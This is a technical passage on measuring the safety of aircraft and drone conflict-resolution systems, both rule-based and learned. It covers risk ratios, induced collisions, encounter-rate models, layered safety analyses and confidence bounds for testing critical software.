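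Rahman and colleagues applied the intrusion prevention rate to two rule-based methods for small drones, modified voltage potential and velocity obstacle. Modified voltage potential pushes the predicted closest point outwards, while velocity obstacle makes the smallest change in velocity that should clear the intruder. They added random errors to the drones' reported positions and velocities, let only 80% of the position updates arrive, and ran each set-up 50,000 times, counting any approach within 50 m as a loss of separation. When two drones converged at an angle of 2° with position errors, modified voltage potential kept them more than 50 m apart in over 98% of runs, compared with about 4% for velocity obstacle.

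| System | Failure counted | Denominator | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna resolver | Unsafe distance or no return to route | Encounters | Over 10,000 | 98% success |
| Diffusion policy, medium traffic | NMAC or timeout | Episodes | 1,000 | 96.9% success |
| PPO policy, medium traffic | NMAC or timeout | Episodes | 1,000 | 96.0% success |
| Transformer policy, one layer | NMAC | Episodes | 1,000 | 0.002 NMACs per episode |
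| Language model trained on rules | NMAC | Aircraft | 10 episodes per layout | 52% to 77% success |
| Modified voltage potential, 2° angle | Approach within 50 m | Conflicts | 50,000 | Over 98% success |
| Velocity obstacle, 2° angle | Approach within 50 m | Conflicts | 50,000 | About 4% success |

No two of these studies use the same failure and the same denominator, so ranking the systems by the last column would be meaningless.

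### Risk ratio and induced collisions

A success rate doesn't show how much of the success is due to the system, because many aircraft in an encounter would have missed each other anyway. The risk ratio corrects for this by dividing the probability of an NMAC with the system by the probability without it, over the same encounters. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every NMAC and causes none, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no overall difference. For TCAS, the 8-fold reduction with one aircraft equipped and the 62-fold reduction with both equipped and responding are risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016. The ownship has the same equipment in both cases, so a risk ratio depends on assumptions about the other aircraft and the crews as well as on the system.

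The failure rate in a test is the risk ratio multiplied by the share of encounters that would end in an NMAC without the system. TCAS on one aircraft, with a risk ratio of 0.125, succeeds in 87.5% of encounters if all of them would otherwise end in an NMAC, and in 99.875% if only one in 100 would.

A success rate can also be converted to a risk ratio, given the share of encounters that would end in an NMAC without the resolver. Suppose a resolver avoids an NMAC in 98% of test encounters. If all the encounters would otherwise have ended in one, its risk ratio is 0.02, almost as good as TCAS on both aircraft. If 10% would have, its risk ratio is 0.2, which is worse than TCAS on one aircraft. If only 2% would have, its risk ratio is 1, so it has not reduced the risk. Most comparisons of learned policies don't include that share. Li and colleagues compared their policy with four other learned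 policies, and Aziz and Wei compared theirs with an earlier network, but neither comparison gives the number of NMACs without a resolver.

Some NMACs happen only because the system manoeuvred. These are induced, and the risk ratio is the sum of two parts:

risk ratio = (unresolved NMACs + induced NMACs) / NMACs without the system

Suppose three of the four NMACs in the invented test also occurred with the resolver switched off, and the fourth was new. The unresolved part is 3/16, the induced part is 1/16, and the total is 0.25. A resolver with four unresolved NMACs and no induced ones would have the same total, but the induced NMAC endangered two aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

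Induced NMACs need a separate count because they come from safe encounters, which are far more common in real traffic than the dangerous encounters that lead to unresolved NMACs. Suppose a resolver prevents 90% of the NMACs that would otherwise happen, but causes an NMAC in one of every 1,000 safe encounters. If its developers test it on 500 dangerous encounters and 500 safe ones, they can expect 50 unresolved NMACs and 0.5 induced ones, for a risk ratio of about 0.1.

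In service, perhaps only one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. A million encounters would then include 1,000 NMACs without the resolver. With it, there would be 100 unresolved NMACs and 999 induced ones, a risk ratio of 1.1. The resolver would have made flying slightly more dangerous despite its excellent test results. With separate counts of unresolved and induced NMACs, the developers could have recalculated the risk for real traffic before putting the resolver into service.

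A manoeuvre can make an encounter worse even when the software has no faults. In one of Rahman and colleagues' calculations, two drones converged at 2° and would have missed each other by 45 m. When the reported velocities contained errors, the velocity-obstacle method sometimes chose a manoeuvre that reduced the predicted miss distance.

### How the choice of encounters moves the rate

Every success rate is an average over the encounters in the test:

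R = Σ w_g · r_g

Here w_g is the share of test encounters of type *g*, and r_g is the system's success rate on that type. A developer can change R by changing the shares, without changing the system.

The angle at which two drones meet can, by itself, greatly change the success rate. Rahman and colleagues drew 10,000 random position errors, applied a single manoeuvre to each and projected the resulting paths. For drones on a collision course at an angle of 30°, the velocity-obstacle method achieved a projected miss of over 50 m every time, but at 2° it did so 1% of the time. Drones that meet at such a shallow angle move slowly relative to each other, so the smallest change that should clear the intruder is tiny and a position error can easily cancel it. The method would score about 90% on a test set with nine encounters at 30° for every one at 2°, and about 11% if those proportions were reversed.

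Traffic density has a smaller effect. The success rate of Li and colleagues' diffusion policy fell from 100% with 24 intruders to 96.9% with 36 and 94.1% with 48. Aziz and Wei's results varied more across route layouts. Their one-layer network averaged 30 seconds of lost separation per episode where three routes merged and 1,569 seconds where routes were random. The overall figure of 678 seconds is the unweighted average of four layouts, including the one used in training, so it depends on which layouts were chosen.

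Easy encounters raise a success rate and hopeless ones lower it. For example, a resolver might leave easy encounters alone, prevent 90% of NMACs in hard ones and prevent none in hopeless ones. If every hard or hopeless encounter would end in an NMAC without the resolver, it fails twice on 80 easy and 20 hard encounters and scores 98%. It scores 90% on 100 hard encounters, and 72% on 80 hard and 20 hopeless ones. The risk ratio, which is the number of NMACs with the resolver divided by the number without it, is 0.1 in the first two tests because easy encounters add no NMACs to either count. It rises to 0.28 in the third test, so the risk ratio removes the effect of easy encounters but not that of hopeless ones.

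Hopeless encounters probably account for much of the Cessna resolver's 2%, since most of its failures began too close to the intruder. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes hopeless situations with more than two aircraft, in which an aircraft must breach at least one of its required distances. Leaving such cases out of a test is reasonable if they can't arise in service. But a late detection or a sudden turn by the intruder could easily start a real encounter at short range, and omitting these cases would then make the resolver look safer than it is.

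### Marking a resolver like a trainee controller

An exam with fixed exercises, such as the one Carvell and colleagues adapted from the NATS trainee course, is one way to hold difficulty constant. Developers of software agents can practise on about 30 other exercises but cannot see the exam exercises.

An agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watches. The instructor grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report to justify each grade. A certified assessor then reads the reports together. To pass, the agent must be satisfactory in every area. There is no fixed pass mark. An isolated small error is unlikely to fail an agent, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

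A pass from an instructor is evidence of sound method, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose an agent lets one aircraft climb towards another's level, with nothing to guarantee separation, and turns it away just in time. The run counts as a success because the aircraft never lose separation. An instructor would mark it down because, under the fail-safe method that NATS teaches, the agent would first stop the climb 1,000 ft below the other aircraft. The fail-safe method leaves more time to recover when a message fails to get through or a pilot is slow to respond.

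The grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues also tested how consistently instructors mark. At least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software agents. But even with perfectly consistent marking, the sample is small. Three exercises contain only 90 minutes of traffic, so an agent that fails in one conflict in 1,000 would probably pass without the instructor seeing a failure.

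## From a success rate to collisions per flight hour

One formula converts a resolution rate into collisions per flight hour:

C = λ × (1 − R) × p + I

- C is the number of collisions per flight hour, which the target limits.
- λ is the encounter rate, in encounters per flight hour before the system acts. Engineers estimate it from radar records, traffic models or simulations in which nobody intervenes.
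- R is the resolution rate, so 1 − R is the share of encounters in which the resolver fails. It comes from tests and has no unit.
- p is the probability that an unresolved encounter ends in a collision. It has no unit either, and engineers can estimate it from the size of the aircraft.
- I is the number of induced collisions per flight hour. To estimate it, developers count how often the resolver turns a safe encounter into an NMAC. They multiply that share by the number of safe encounters per hour and by the chance that an NMAC is a collision.

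Simple geometry gives a rough value of p. Two airliners, modelled as boxes 120 ft wide and 40 ft high, touch if their centres pass within 120 ft sideways and 40 ft vertically of each other. Seen from ahead, this is a window of 240 by 80 ft. The NMAC window is 1,000 by 200 ft, so if miss distances are spread evenly over it, 9.6% of NMACs are collisions. For two light aircraft 36 ft wide and 9 ft high, the figure is about 0.6%.

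λ and R must refer to the same encounters. If λ counts only encounters that would become NMACs without the system, R has to come from encounters of that kind too, and 1 − R is then the unresolved part of the risk ratio. The count must also match the target. Each encounter involves two aircraft, so a rate that counts it once for each aircraft is twice the rate that counts each pair once.

### A running example

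The following inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements:

- There are 10⁻⁴ encounters per flight hour that would become an NMAC if nobody acted, counting each pair once.
- One NMAC in ten is a collision.
- The resolver induces no collisions.
- The target is 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour.

Without a resolver, there would be 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour, or one every 100,000 hours. With a 98% resolution rate, the result is:

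10⁻⁴ × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour

That is one collision every 5 million hours, which is close to the record of American general aviation and 200 times the target rate. To meet the target, the resolver may fail in at most 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ of these encounters, so it needs a resolution rate of at least 99.99% rather than 98%.

| Assumption changed | Collisions per flight hour at 98% | Multiple of target | Resolution rate needed |
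|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 200 | 99.99% |
| Encounter rate ten times lower (10⁻⁵) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 99.9% |
| Encounter rate ten times higher (10⁻³) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 99.999% |
| 28% of NMACs are collisions | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 560 | 99.996% |

Every tenfold increase in the encounter rate adds another nine to the required resolution rate. A developer who doesn't know the encounter rate to within a factor of ten therefore can't tell whether 99.9% or 99.999% is enough.

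The assumption that the resolver induces no collisions also matters. Suppose there are 0.1 harmless encounters per flight hour, or 1,000 for every dangerous one. If the resolver induced an NMAC in one of every 10 million harmless encounters, that would be enough to reach the target rate, even if it prevented every other NMAC.

### Encounter rates from radar

A NASA study, *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, counted encounters in 21 days of American air defence radar data from 2012, for aircraft between 500 ft above the ground and 18,000 ft. Two aircraft had an encounter when their heights differed by no more than 2,000 ft and a measure called modified tau was at most 100 seconds:

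τ = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

Here r is the distance between the aircraft and D is 4,000 ft. Tau is set to zero inside 4,000 ft, so two aircraft flying side by side within that distance meet the condition even though they are hardly closing. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots meet it when they are about 8.4 nautical miles apart.

Flights under instrument flight rules (IFR), which include nearly all airliners, had 2.59 encounters per flight hour. About 2.04 of these were with other IFR flights and the rest with aircraft flying under visual flight rules (VFR). The study then simulated about 20,000 drone flights a day through the recorded VFR traffic, on 18 kinds of mission such as carrying cargo and monitoring fires. The drones took no action to avoid VFR aircraft and averaged 0.225 encounters with them per flight hour.

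Most of these encounters were harmless, since the definition sets no limit on how far apart the aircraft will pass. At the running example's rate of 10⁻⁴ NMACs per flight hour with no resolver, one drone encounter in 2,250 would become an NMAC. Multiplying 0.225 encounters per flight hour by a 2% failure rate measured only on dangerous encounters would give 4.5 × 10⁻³ NMACs per flight hour, which is 45 times the rate with no resolver.

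Radar records don't include the height of aircraft without transponders, so the study gave each of these aircraft a single cruising altitude, which leaves out encounters during their climbs and descents. The records also lack the NMACs that controllers prevented by separating IFR flights from each other. Simulating flights through recorded traffic avoids this second problem, because nobody steered the recorded aircraft away from the simulated ones. *Quantifying specific operation airborne collision risk through Monte Carlo simulation* describes a similar method for a single planned drone operation, with traffic based on surveillance data from the area where the drone will fly.

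NASA wanted the encounter rates in order to work out what risk ratio a drone's detect-and-avoid system needs:

required risk ratio = target / (encounter rate × chance of a collision per encounter without the system)

In the running example, the required ratio is 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴. The study supplied the encounter rates but not the chance that an encounter leads to a collision, which affects the required ratio just as much. If one drone encounter in 1,000 would become an NMAC and one NMAC in ten would be a collision, the drone's system would need a risk ratio of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to meet a target of 10⁻⁹. For comparison, the modelled ratio for TCAS on both aircraft is about 0.016.

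### Encounter rates from traffic models

Where the traffic doesn't exist yet, engineers can calculate an encounter rate from its expected density. A gas model treats aircraft like molecules moving in random directions. An aircraft in level flight sweeps out a strip of airspace twice as wide as the NMAC radius, and it has an encounter with every aircraft in that strip:

encounters per hour = n × 2r × v

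Here n is the number of aircraft per square nautical mile at the same level, r is the NMAC radius and v is the average speed of the aircraft relative to the others.

For example, *iFly in BlueSky* (van Baardwijk, 2026) simulated traffic with a planned density of 35 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, all at one level and at speeds of 450 to 500 knots. If their headings were random, their average relative speed would be about 605 knots. The formula then gives one NMAC per aircraft about every three hours if nobody acts. Counting each pair once gives 0.17 NMACs per flight hour, which is 1,700 times the rate in the running example.

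The gas model also explains why collisions rise with the square of the traffic. Doubling the number of aircraft doubles the encounters that each one has, so the total number of encounters quadruples. But real traffic isn't random. Routes and flight levels keep many aircraft apart and bring others together where routes cross, so the model's estimate can be too high or too low.

Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, model the crossings directly, treating each route as a stream of aircraft with random gaps. They define a conflict as an actual loss of separation, not a predicted one. If two routes cross at right angles and everyone flies at 458 knots, two aircraft lose 5-mile separation when they reach the crossing less than about 56 seconds apart. The probability of a conflict depends on the distribution of the gaps,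 and adding up the conflicts expected from every pair of routes gives a rate for a block of airspace.

Kendall and Clarke applied the method to hexagonal blocks with sides of 15 nautical miles. In light traffic, blocks with three entry and three exit points had fewer conflicts per aircraft than blocks with seven of each, because fewer routes interacted. In heavy traffic, the blocks with fewer points had more conflicts per aircraft, because their entry routes were nearly full and aircraft on the same route began to conflict with each other. Sending all aircraft through a central waypoint produced more conflicts than direct routes.

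Their results are conflicts per hour in a block and conflicts per aircraft passing through it. Dividing the second figure by the time each aircraft spends in the block gives a rate per flight hour. Crossing 26 nautical miles at 458 knots takes 3.4 minutes, so one conflict per 100 aircraft is about 0.18 conflicts per flight hour. If the aircraft are at the same level and miss distances are evenly spread, about 1.6% of approaches within 5 nautical miles are also within 500 ft and would be NMACs, or about 0.003 per flight hour.

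Kendall and Clarke present their formulas as upper bounds, and their approximation was up to about 24% too high when compared with simulation. However, the printed formula for crossing routes includes only the next aircraft on the other route, omits the one that has just passed, and then halves the total to avoid counting pairs twice. With random arrivals in light traffic, this gives about half the true rate, so the result may not be an upper bound.

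### Adding a last layer

Suppose the aircraft in the running example also carry a collision avoidance system that cuts the remaining risk by a factor of 8, as TCAS does in models where one aircraft has it. If the two layers fail independently, a 98% resolution rate gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, which is 25 times the target. The required resolution rate falls from 99.99% to 99.92%. ICAO doesn't allow credit for this reduction when it assesses the separation layer by itself, but a developer estimating the total number of collisions would want to include it.

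The factor of 8 is an average over all the encounters in the TCAS model. The calculation needs the chance that the last layer fails in encounters where the resolver has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(resolver fails) × P(last layer fails | resolver fails)

The second factor is 1/8 only if the two systems fail independently. A faulty position source that misleads both would make it larger. Suppose the resolver succeeds in 99.92% of encounters, so it fails in 8 out of 10,000, and one of those 8 failures comes from a position error that also disables the last layer. That failure contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, which equals the entire target. The other seven add nearly as much, for a total of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. If the position error occurred in one encounter in 1,000, the collision rate would be at least 10⁻⁸ even with a perfect network.

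Two systems with no parts in common can still fail together, because some encounters are hard for both. Suppose the last layer fails in 5% of easy encounters and 80% of hard ones, and one encounter in ten is hard. It then fails in 12.5% of encounters on average, which gives the assumed eightfold reduction in risk. But if the resolver fails only in hard encounters, the last layer receives only hard ones. It then cuts the risk by a factor of only 1.25, and the resolver again needs a success rate of nearly 99.99%.

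### NASA's analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept

In a NASA risk analysis, most of the risk came from aircraft that the automation couldn't locate. The Advanced Airspace Concept is a proposed system in which computers on the ground detect conflicts and send instructions to the aircraft. Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, modelled it with four layers:

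- Autoresolver, the main program, handles conflicts 3 to 20 minutes before a loss of separation.
- TSAFE, a simpler backup program, handles the last three minutes.
- TCAS works on board as it does today.
- Pilots look out of the window.

As in the running example, the calculation starts from pairs of aircraft that would have an NMAC if nobody acted. Thipphavong identified five combinations of failures that let the NMAC happen and split each into steps. For example, the probability that an aircraft can't be located and the NMAC then happens is P(not located) × P(TCAS and pilots fail | not located). The simulation of the second step starts from cases that failed in the first. If a dead transponder caused the first failure, it is still dead when TCAS has to use it, so the calculation accounts for that dependence between the layers.

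| What fails, in addition to TCAS and the pilots | NMACs per potential NMAC | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The ground can't locate at least one aircraft | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 93% |
| Neither ground program detects the conflict | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6% |
| The other three combinations | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Under 0.1% |

About 3 in 100 million potential NMACs got past all four layers, and about 1 in 100 million ended in a collision. The ground can lose track of an aircraft if its transponder fails, if the ground station's data don't reach the computers, or if satellite positioning and radar fail together. The transponder also links the layers, because it answers the radar, broadcasts the aircraft's position, receives TSAFE's instructions and supports TCAS. When it fails, sometimes only the pilots' eyesight is left. The model may overstate this risk because it leaves out primary radar, which can show an aircraft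 whose transponder has failed.

Thipphavong then changed one input at a time:

| Change | Average years between collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 246 |
| Transponder fails 10 times as often | 157 |
| Transponder fails 100 times as often | 10 |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid in 50% of cases, up from 30% | 141 |
| 50% of NMACs are collisions, up from 28% | 143 |
| Conflict detection fails 20% more often | 101 |

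In the last row, a 20% increase in the failure rate cuts the reported time between NMACs from 87 years to 45, which is surprising because missed conflicts caused only 6% of the NMACs. The likely reason is that the ground programs try again every 30 seconds over eight minutes, and these 16 attempts are independent in the model. The increase therefore makes 16 failures in a row about 18 times as likely (1.2¹⁶), which is roughly enough to explain the drop. A learned resolver's attempts would probably be less independent. If a network misjudges a conflict, it may well misjudge it again 30 seconds later, because the geometry has barely changed.

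The model also assumes that every resolution the programs find and deliver is flown correctly and works, and the programs fail to find one only once in a million times. Suppose a learned resolver replaced both ground programs and failed in 2% of potential NMACs. In the model, parts of TCAS other than the transponder and speaker fail on at least one of two aircraft about 19% of the time, and pilots then fail to see and avoid 30% of the time. The share of potential NMACs that became actual ones would be about 0.02 × 0.19 × 0.30 = 1.1 × 10⁻³, or nearly 40,000 times Thipphavong's estimate.

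At an assumed 15 million flight hours a year, one collision every 246 years is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ collisions per flight hour, which would meet the running example's target. Thipphavong's figures also imply about 400,000 potential NMACs a year, or 0.027 per flight hour at the same assumed traffic volume. That is 270 times the running example's rate. The modelled system could meet the target at such a high encounter rate only because its layers almost never failed together.

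### Secondary conflicts and self-separation

A resolver can also change the encounter rate, because some of its manoeuvres create secondary conflicts with other aircraft. Suppose each manoeuvre creates d new encounters on average, each as dangerous as the first. These lead to more manoeuvres and more encounters, so each original encounter grows into a total of:

1 + d + d² + … = 1 / (1 − d)

If d is 0.5, the number of encounters doubles. In the running example, a 98% resolver would then have 4 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, and meeting the target would require a 99.995% success rate. If d is 0.9, the number of encounters rises tenfold, and it grows without limit as d approaches 1.

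To measure the effect, researchers run the same traffic with the resolver on and off. They compare the two conflict frequencies using the domino effect parameter:

D = (conflicts with resolver − conflicts without) / conflicts without

The effect can be tiny in light traffic. NASA's radar study repeated four days of its drone simulations with Autoresolver separating the drones from crewed IFR flights, and the drones' encounters with VFR aircraft rose by only about 1%. But Autoresolver moved a drone only once in about 14 flight hours, so this result can't be applied to crowded airspace.

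The European iFly project studied far denser traffic. In its A3 concept, each aircraft broadcasts its planned route and resolves its own conflicts without a controller. iFly used rare-event simulations, which concentrate computing time on the few runs that lead towards a collision, and found that A3 could safely handle very high en route traffic. Safety didn't suddenly break down as density increased, and aircraft needed no extra buffer beyond the separation minimum. These results were better than A3's designers had expected.

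In a 2026 thesis, van Baardwijk rebuilt A3's conflict resolution in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator, and compared it with modified voltage potential, the method Rahman and colleagues tested on small drones. A3 looks up to 10 minutes ahead along planned routes. When a conflict is more than three minutes away, the lower-priority aircraft turns. Modified voltage potential projects each aircraft's current velocity five minutes ahead in a straight line, and both aircraft change heading and speed. The main tests used 35, 40 and 45 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles at a single flight level, without wind.

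A3 had far fewer conflicts and losses of separation than modified voltage potential at all three densities, and a much lower domino effect parameter. Part of the difference arose because the two methods changed the traffic density. Modified voltage potential slowed aircraft down, so they stayed longer in the measured area and the density there rose well above the planned level. With A3, the density fell below that level, probably because aircraft made detours outside the area. The encounter rates therefore differed, although both methods started with identical traffic.

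A rate per flight hour can hide the effect of slowing down. If every aircraft flew 10% slower and departures continued at the same pace, density would rise by about 11% and relative speeds would fall by 10%. The gas model would give the same number of encounters per flight hour, but each flight would last about 11% longer and so have about 11% more encounters.

A3 had fewer losses of separation than modified voltage potential, but some were more severe. In these, aircraft came closer than two-thirds of the required distance, which never happened with modified voltage potential. At the highest density, A3 produced such close encounters more than 30 times as often as van Baardwijk expected from a published figure for controlled British airspace. Applying the same p to both methods' losses of separation would therefore understate A3's collision risk relative to that of modified voltage potential.

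These deep losses are weak evidence against iFly's original result. Van Baardwijk ran each scenario only once per method and suspects that the new code differs from the original. For instance, the new version adds an unintended 10-second delay to every short-term resolution. The original specification names the function that chooses medium-term manoeuvres but doesn't describe its algorithm. iFly's safety estimate applies to the program its team simulated, and a second team working from the specification could build one with a different collision rate.

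### NASA's method for drone traffic

NASA's 2024 method for small drones starts with each operator reserving a volume of airspace for a set time. An automated service rejects reservations that overlap. The industry standard requires a drone to be inside its volume for at least 95% of its flight time, so it can still stray and collide with a drone in a neighbouring volume.

Xue, Kuo and colleagues, in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, add the assumption that a drone's position follows a bell curve. They then calculate the probability P that two drones are close enough to collide, given their volumes. They multiply P by the time t, in hours, for which both volumes are active, add up all the pairs and divide by the total flight time T:

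C = Σ (P × t) / Σ T

If P is 1% and both volumes are active for 20 minutes, the pair contributes about 0.0033 "collision-hours". For box-shaped volumes, Xue and colleagues average the results for two ellipses, one that fits inside each box and one that encloses it. To test a reservation service, they would run it on a set of typical missions and compare C with the target.

They found that banning overlapping volumes isn't enough and that the service should also leave buffers between them. This model includes no resolver or other avoiding action, so it could help estimate the encounter rate that a learned resolver would face after strategic separation if an NMAC volume replaced the collision zone.

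Xue and colleagues describe C as collisions per flight hour, but their formula multiplies a probability by hours and then divides by hours, so C has no unit. If P is the probability at any given moment, C is the share of flight time during which two drones overlap. Dividing C by the average length of an overlap gives collisions per flight hour. SEASMA's formula for the South China Sea routes makes this conversion with its bracket of speeds and aircraft sizes. If an overlap lasts one second, a C of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour.

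Xue and colleagues also found that the choice of test missions strongly affects the assessment, and they recommend representative, sufficiently complex missions. Since the method divides total risk by total flight time, adding quiet missions lowers the result. A service that scored 10⁻⁸ per flight hour over 100 busy hours would score 10⁻⁹ if the tester added 900 hours in which drones never came near each other.

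## How many tests a bound needs

The running example treats a 98% resolution rate as exact, but a developer can only estimate the rate from a limited number of test encounters, whose results depend partly on chance. A resolver that fails in 2% of encounters in the long run has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of resolving 50 test encounters without a failure, in which case its developer would report a rate of 100%.

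A safety argument therefore needs an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it exceeds the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

### Bounds with and without failures

Let f be the true failure rate per encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, the 95% bound is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

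(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99% confidence, it becomes the natural logarithm of 100, which gives 4.6/n. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the same rule for engineers. A claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses requires 3,000 failure-free uses at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

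If the test includes k failures, the exact binomial bound is the value of f at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters fail. When failures are rare, the bound is close to a fixed number divided by n, and that number depends only on k:

| Failures in the test | 95% bound | Encounters needed for a bound of 10⁻⁴ |
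|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 20 | 29.1/n | 291,000 |

An observed success rate of 98% gives an upper bound of 6.2% on the failure rate after 100 encounters, 2.9% after 1,000 and 2.25% after 10,000.

Some published comparisons rest on very few failures. Aziz and Wei's averages over 1,000 episodes imply one NMAC for their two-layer network and two for the one-layer version. The bounds are 4.7 and 6.3 NMACs per 1,000 episodes, so the test can't show which network is safer. By contrast, Li and colleagues' diffusion policy had NMACs in 3 of 1,000 episodes and the PPO policy in 39, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

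In the running example, a perfect score in 10,000 dangerous encounters bounds the failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴. With the assumed encounter rate and collision share, the bound on collisions is:

10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

That is still three times the target. The resolver needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹.

A resolver that only just meets the requirement will probably fail this test. A resolver with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 10⁻⁵ the chance is 74%. A developer therefore needs a system with a failure rate about ten times lower than the permitted rate to have a good chance of passing.

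Bounding the rate of induced NMACs takes a much larger test. With the harmless traffic assumed earlier, a rate of one induced NMAC per 10 million encounters uses up the whole target. Ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence takes 30 million harmless encounters with no induced NMAC.

### The case against direct testing

A developer could avoid assumptions about encounter rates by counting collisions in ordinary flying. Bounding the collision rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour would require aircraft with the resolver to fly 3 × 10⁹ hours without a collision, about 40 years of the world's present jet traffic.

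Butler and Finelli made this argument about critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

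They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the trend in a program's failure rate as programmers find and repair faults. They fitted one to data from a program with six repairs. At ten inputs a second, the extrapolated trend reached the required failure rate only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

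The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the majority output will be wrong about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If they don't, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻². In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Even a very long test could miss shared failures in very reliable software. If they happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none.

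Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice each have limits, and that even together they can fall short by several orders of magnitude. They denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. The level of dependability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can do.

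The same argument applies to self-driving cars. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an automated car would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Kalra and Paddock's 2016 paper on this subject alongside Butler and Finelli's.

### Testing encounters instead of hours

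A resolver is easier to test than a flight control system because dangerous encounters are rare. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing takes less time if a system seldom receives an input and a computer can test each input quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. They set aside systems with such infrequent inputs because these are not usually real-time systems.

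In the running example, an aircraft has one dangerous encounter per 10,000 flight hours. Simulating 30,000 of them at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours of simulated flight instead of 3 billion hours in the air. But this saving depends on the assumed encounter rate and collision share.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the program that decides whether each test passed. If that program checks positions too rarely and misses an NMAC, 30,000 recorded successes don't support the bound.

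Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves, which assume that software has the same chance of success each time it runs. A program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run would pass the first 65,535 and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could run correctly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin accepts the statistics if the software starts every run from the same known state, so that earlier runs can't affect later ones. A network that keeps no memory between encounters meets this condition, but the software that tracks the intruder may not. Hidden dependencies are another danger. Ladkin describes an assessment in which developers were certain their software didn't rely on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

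### What prior evidence contributes

Test results are rarely the only evidence. Engineers also know how they built the system, what reviewers found and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it requires a prior (a probability distribution over all possible failure rates), which few experts can supply.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask the expert for one statement only: a probability of 1 − x that the failure rate is no higher than y. They then use the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. Before any tests, it puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The expected failure rate is:

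x + y − xy

A single success rules out certain failure. After n successes and no failures, the most pessimistic prior puts the probability x on some rate z above y, and the expected failure rate is:

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The assessor chooses z to make this as large as possible. A very high z has little effect, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed in the tests. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 0.0005. The worst-case expected failure rate falls from 0.010495 before testing to 0.000573 after 50 successes.

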